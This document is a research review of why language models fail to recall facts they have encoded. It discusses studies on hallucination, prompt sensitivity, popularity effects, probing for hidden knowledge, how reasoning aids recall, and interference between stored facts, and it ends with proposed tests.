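In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked each of three models (7 to 9 billion parameters) every question six times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were, and excluded the rest. They then repeated the known questions under four altered prompts. The mildest requested factual and precise answers, and the harshest began with three wrong answers to other questions.

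The models got 4–14% of the known facts wrong under the three milder prompts and 11–24% under the harshest. Mistral 7B had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when prompted for factual answers. Adding an instruction to be accurate, despite any flaws in the text, corrected 9–51% of the errors on known facts, compared with 1–3% of the errors on unknown facts.

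Part of that contrast comes from how the facts were labeled. The models had already answered the first group correctly under another prompt, so almost any change of prompt might restore some of those answers. The method also leaves out facts that a model gets right only sometimes, which probably include many about rare entities.

Kim and colleagues count an error as recoverable if a single rewording or change of settings gives the right answer. With ten rewordings, 62% of the errors they studied in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were recoverable. This rule is generous, because a typical recoverable question got the right answer under only about one rewording in six to eight, and guessing could account for some of these successes. If a guess has a one-in-20 chance of being right, ten independent guesses will include a right one about 40% of the time. However, further rewordings might recover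 more errors, so the number of remaining errors is only an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge.

Another 36% of the errors persisted under every condition, and the model expressed no doubt about them. When some prompts invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, this share fell to 4%, and the share in which it expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. So for most of these questions, the model had some usable signal that it lacked the answer.

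### Completing the original text

Calderon and colleagues built a more systematic test from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia and gave it to 13 models. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given its original context. For example, one text describes how three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with a bassist, and stops just before the bassist's name, Bobby Paterson. The model passes if it either continues the text with his name or gives the name in answer to a question placed at the end of the text.

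A fact counts as known only if the model can answer four questions about it without seeing the text. Two are different wordings of a question whose answer is the bassist, and the other two reverse the question so that the answer is the band. The model answers each task eight times, and more than half of the gradable answers must be right. The researchers also tested the questions with thinking, where the model writes intermediate text before answering.

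| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 66% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 37% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 1% | 2% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded but could not directly recall about 26% of the facts, and GPT-5 about 34%. Larger Gemma models encoded far more facts than smaller ones, but they failed the recall questions for many of the additional facts.

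The definitions create some of this gap. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks, independently. It will pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 99% of the time, but all four questions only 66% of the time, even though all six tasks are equally hard. Real results are not independent, especially for two wordings of the same question, so this example exaggerates the effect.

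Reversed questions account for much of the remaining failure. GPT-5 passed both wordings of the ordinary question, which follows the order of the original text, for 83% of encoded facts, and both wordings of the reversed question for 74%. It therefore failed at least one wording of the ordinary question for about 17% of encoded facts, roughly half the share that failed the full test.

### What the popularity results show

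Calderon and colleagues ranked Wikipedia pages by page views and compared facts from the least and most popular fifths. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the unpopular facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded unpopular facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones, a gap of 21.3 points. In frontier models, the recall gap often exceeded 25 points. The researchers conclude that these models store rare facts but have trouble retrieving them.

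Differences in percentage points understate the effect of popularity on encoding, because Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly all facts. It failed to encode 5.5% of unpopular facts and 0.5% of popular ones, an 11-fold difference. Among the facts it did encode, it failed to recall 36.7% of unpopular ones and 15.4% of popular ones, only a 2.4-fold difference. But recall failures were much more common to begin with, so they still make up about four-fifths of the additional failures on unpopular facts.

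The pattern also depends on model size. In Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, the recall gap was not clearly larger than the encoding gap, so missing knowledge remains a major reason small models fail on rare facts. Much of the experimental work on interference uses models of this size.

Even the unpopular facts are not especially rare. They come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data, and page views measure interest in a page rather than how often a fact appears in text. A sculptor whose birthplace appears once on a gallery's website is a harder case. The results show that frontier models can fail to recall facts they have encoded, but they don't measure how many facts the models encode about such a person.

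### Could the context give the answer away?

The original texts, which have a median length of 100 words, might let a model infer an answer it has never stored. For example, an account of a battle might narrow its date to two or three years, but no description of a Glasgow band would reveal the name Bobby Paterson to a reader who didn't know it.

Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by screening out guessable answers and turning off thinking in the encoding tasks. Gemma 3 1B's low score also suggests that the texts rarely reveal the answer directly. But a model that small would be poor at inference as well as recall, so its score is little evidence of what GPT-5 could infer.

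A better control would use new texts in the same style about invented people or events after the end of the training data. The model could not have stored those facts, so any correct completions would measure inference. Suppose GPT-5 completed 30% of them correctly. If inference worked equally well on real facts that the model had not stored, a score of 95% would mean that it had stored about 93%. Inference at that rate would therefore change the very high scores only slightly, but it would lower Gemma 3 27B's 76% to about 66%.

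A weakly stored fact could also score high in context. The text supplies many cues at once, and if they all favor that fact, the model might retrieve it even if a bare question would not be enough. This could happen with rare facts even without interference from other facts.

### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts for which they failed the encoding tasks. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest, with Gemini 3 Pro gaining 20.1 points on unpopular facts and 11.3 on popular ones. It also made these models more consistent, so the gain didn't come merely from trying a wider variety of answers.

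The dependence on encoding suggests that thinking helps a model retrieve facts it has stored. Inference could also explain part of this pattern, because a model that can work out an answer from the original text might also work it out by thinking.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested why reasoning helps by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single repetition helped less, so the model was using the extra computation. The simple additive memory can't explain this, since its readout doesn't improve with extra time, but a memory that used each readout as its next query might explain it.

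Over many attempts, filler never matched real reasoning. The researchers therefore extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and included the rest with the question. This list helped more than filler of similar length, even with thinking switched off. In one case, Gemini failed to name the tenth king of Nepal but succeeded when given a list of the first nine. Naming related facts seems to provide extra cues for recalling the right one.

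A model's reasoning can cue a wrong answer as well as a right one. On the first set of questions, 41% of reasoning texts with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26% of those with at least one false fact. Harder questions tend to produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the difference was smaller but remained.

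Models may also underuse this way of searching their memory. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reasoning models do not recall as well as they can by default, and reinforcement learning can improve their recall.

### Answers that the model ranks but never gives

Internal tests look for stored facts in the model's vectors instead of its replies. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs right answers with wrong ones and defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. It compares scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal vectors. If the probe ranks answers better, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

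One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The researchers paired each of two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones. The output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe measured 40% more knowledge on average than the best score based on outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong answer the model did produce.

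That is good evidence that sampling can miss stored information, but ranking an answer is easier than recalling it. A probe might rank an answer highly because it sounds plausible for the question, as "Volvo Buses" does when the question contains the word "Volvo". Inserting the right answer to another question of the same kind would show how often the probe ranks an answer highly because it sounds plausible.

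The BMW answer is the kind of error we would expect from interference. It is correct for a different, probably more common entity that shares part of the name, and it would be a strange guess for anything called a Volvo.

### Losing at the output

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, followed the right answer through the layers of the model to the point where another answer beats it. They used PopQA questions and examined only the first token of each answer. The token counts as readable if, in the middle layers, it scores higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. (These are results from the corrected version. An earlier one misread the final layer.)

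In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a trained probe could read the correct answer from the models' layers in 27–31% of failures. A control probe trained on random labels did so in 10–15%, close to the one in nine expected by chance when the correct answer has eight rivals. Two other methods of reading the layers found the correct answer in 23–43% of failures, but often not in the same ones. All three methods found it in only 10–16%.

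Whether the model gives the right token depends on its margin at the output. Ruscio and Thompson split each token's final score into a baseline *b*, which is the token's score when the final vector is replaced by its average over many questions, and a remainder *c* that depends on the particular question. The margin is then

*M* = [*b*(right) − *b*(rival)] + [*c*(right) − *c*(rival)]

If the rival's baseline score is 1.2 higher than the right token's, the question must shift the scores by more than 1.2 towards the right token for the model to choose it. The rival had the higher baseline score in 67–82% of failures. Baseline scores also rose with a token's frequency in ordinary text, with correlations of 0.50–0.57. A preference for common words could therefore produce some wrong answers without interference from any particular fact.

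But that preference seems to explain few errors by itself. When the researchers removed the part of the final vector most associated with frequency, they recovered the right token in only 2–5% of failures. The baseline result also has a selection effect, since the rival is by definition the highest-scoring wrong token.

Other edits directly changed the balance between the two tokens. Raising the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers made it win in 83–92% of failures. This is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact, because a large enough push would make any token win. Readable failures were somewhat harder to correct than unreadable ones with similar margins.

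Lowering the rival answer's support to a typical level corrected only 3–8% of failures. If a single competing fact usually caused the failure, this edit should have worked more often. The result fits a weak trace or random crosstalk better, because in those cases another wrong answer would take the rival's place. It doesn't rule out interference in earlier layers, which could have weakened the right answer before it reached the output.

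Even when the edit supplied the right first token, the complete answer was correct in only 31–38% of the original failures. Some models may have stored the start of a name more firmly than the rest of it. A correct first token is also a hint, so some of the completed answers may be guesses.

The clearest cases of recall failure came from asking the same question with different formatting and instructions. Ruscio and Thompson found 18–45 cases per model in which one version of the prompt succeeded and another failed. Copying the internal vector from the successful version into the later layers of the failing one recovered the first token in 56–89% of these cases. A vector from a different question did so in at most 12%. So the model had stored something specific to the fact, but too little of it reached the output when the prompt failed.

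### Competing and absent memories

Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, propose another internal test. They taught Qwen2.5-3B the five-digit codes of 1,600 invented entities and recorded the model's final vector when it recalled each one. They treat each recorded vector as the centre of a basin, a region towards which a stored fact draws the model's internal state.

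The vector lay within 32 units of the nearest centre for entities the model had learned, and more than 104 units away for unseen ones. The model often gave a confident code for unseen entities, so distance separated recall from missing knowledge much better than the model's output probabilities did.

The distance measure worked poorly for facts that were stored but contested. When the prompt gave an entity a different code from the one the model had learned, the distance was about 102 units, almost as large as for unseen entities. The nearest centre was still the entity's own in 96% of cases. A large distance may therefore mean that the fact is missing or that something has disrupted its retrieval. The experiment also tested competition between memory and the prompt, so it doesn't show how two stored facts compete.

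The wrong codes for unseen entities are more relevant to interference. They matched a stored code 17–21 times as often as chance, so learned values did intrude. About 16% of the matching codes belonged to the entity with the nearest centre, far more than the one in 1,600 expected from a random choice, but this leaves most of the matches unexplained. Liang and colleagues attribute the rest to a general bias at the output, though random crosstalk from many stored codes might produce a similar pattern.

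### Is a recall failure interference?

A model may answer a question wrongly because the question is too unlike the original training text. Suppose the model stored an obscure sculptor's birthplace, Graz, with strength 1, under a key that includes much of the surrounding article. It also stored a famous sculptor's birthplace, Vienna, with strength 5. A short question about the obscure sculptor overlaps the first key by 0.4 and the second by 0.1. Multiplying strength by overlap gives Graz a score of 0.4 and Vienna 0.5, so the model answers Vienna.

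If the prompt includes the start of the article, the overlap with the right key might rise to 0.9, and Graz would then outscore the wrong answer, 0.9 to 0.5. Deleting the stored association for the famous sculptor would also correct the answer to the short question. This error requires both the poor cue and the interference, so restoring an answer by adding context doesn't rule out interference.

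An association that runs in only one direction, such as from a band to its bassist but not back, is a more distinct cause. The larger models that Calderon and colleagues tested failed only on reversed questions for 40–50% of the facts they did not directly know. In multiple-choice form, however, reversed questions were no harder than ordinary ones, and were easier for nine of the 13 models. The models could therefore use the association to recognise answers they had failed to produce.

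The possible causes make different predictions:

| Cause | Rewording | Added context | Multiple choice | Thinking | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact never stored | Only lucky guesses | Helps only through inference | Near chance among equally plausible options | Little help without clues | A plausible or common answer |
| Cue unlike the training text | Familiar wording helps | Original setting helps | Often correct | Helps if it recreates the setting | No particular source |
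| Interference from a similar fact | Stressing what distinguishes the subject helps | Unique details help; details shared with the rival hurt | Worse when the rival's answer is an option | Facts about the subject help; facts about the rival hurt | The similar fact's value |
| Preference for frequent words | Little change | Helps if it adds enough support for the answer | Worse when a common wrong answer is an option | Helps if it adds enough support for the answer | The same common answers for many subjects |
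| One-directional association | Helps only if it restores the learned direction | Helps if it restores the learned direction | Often correct | Helps if it finds and checks candidates | No particular source |

These are tendencies, and one error can have several causes. Paraphrase is a weak test on its own. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in average performance between formal and natural wordings, but individual facts could still have changed in opposite directions, as Kim and colleagues found for many facts.

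The wrong answer itself is more informative, but recall studies usually discard it after marking it wrong. Calderon and colleagues collected about 4.5 million responses. Among the errors on encoded facts, researchers could check how often the wrong answer would be correct for a similar entity. To rule out popular guesses, they would also need to count how often the same answer appears in response to comparable questions about unrelated entities.

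A multiple-choice test could check directly whether interference caused a recall failure. For each encoded fact that a model fails to recall, one set of options would include the similar entity's answer, and another would replace it with an equally common answer from an unrelated entity. If interference caused the failure, the model should choose the similar entity's answer much more often than its replacement. Repeating the test on facts from popular and unpopular pages would show whether the model makes this error more often on rarer facts.
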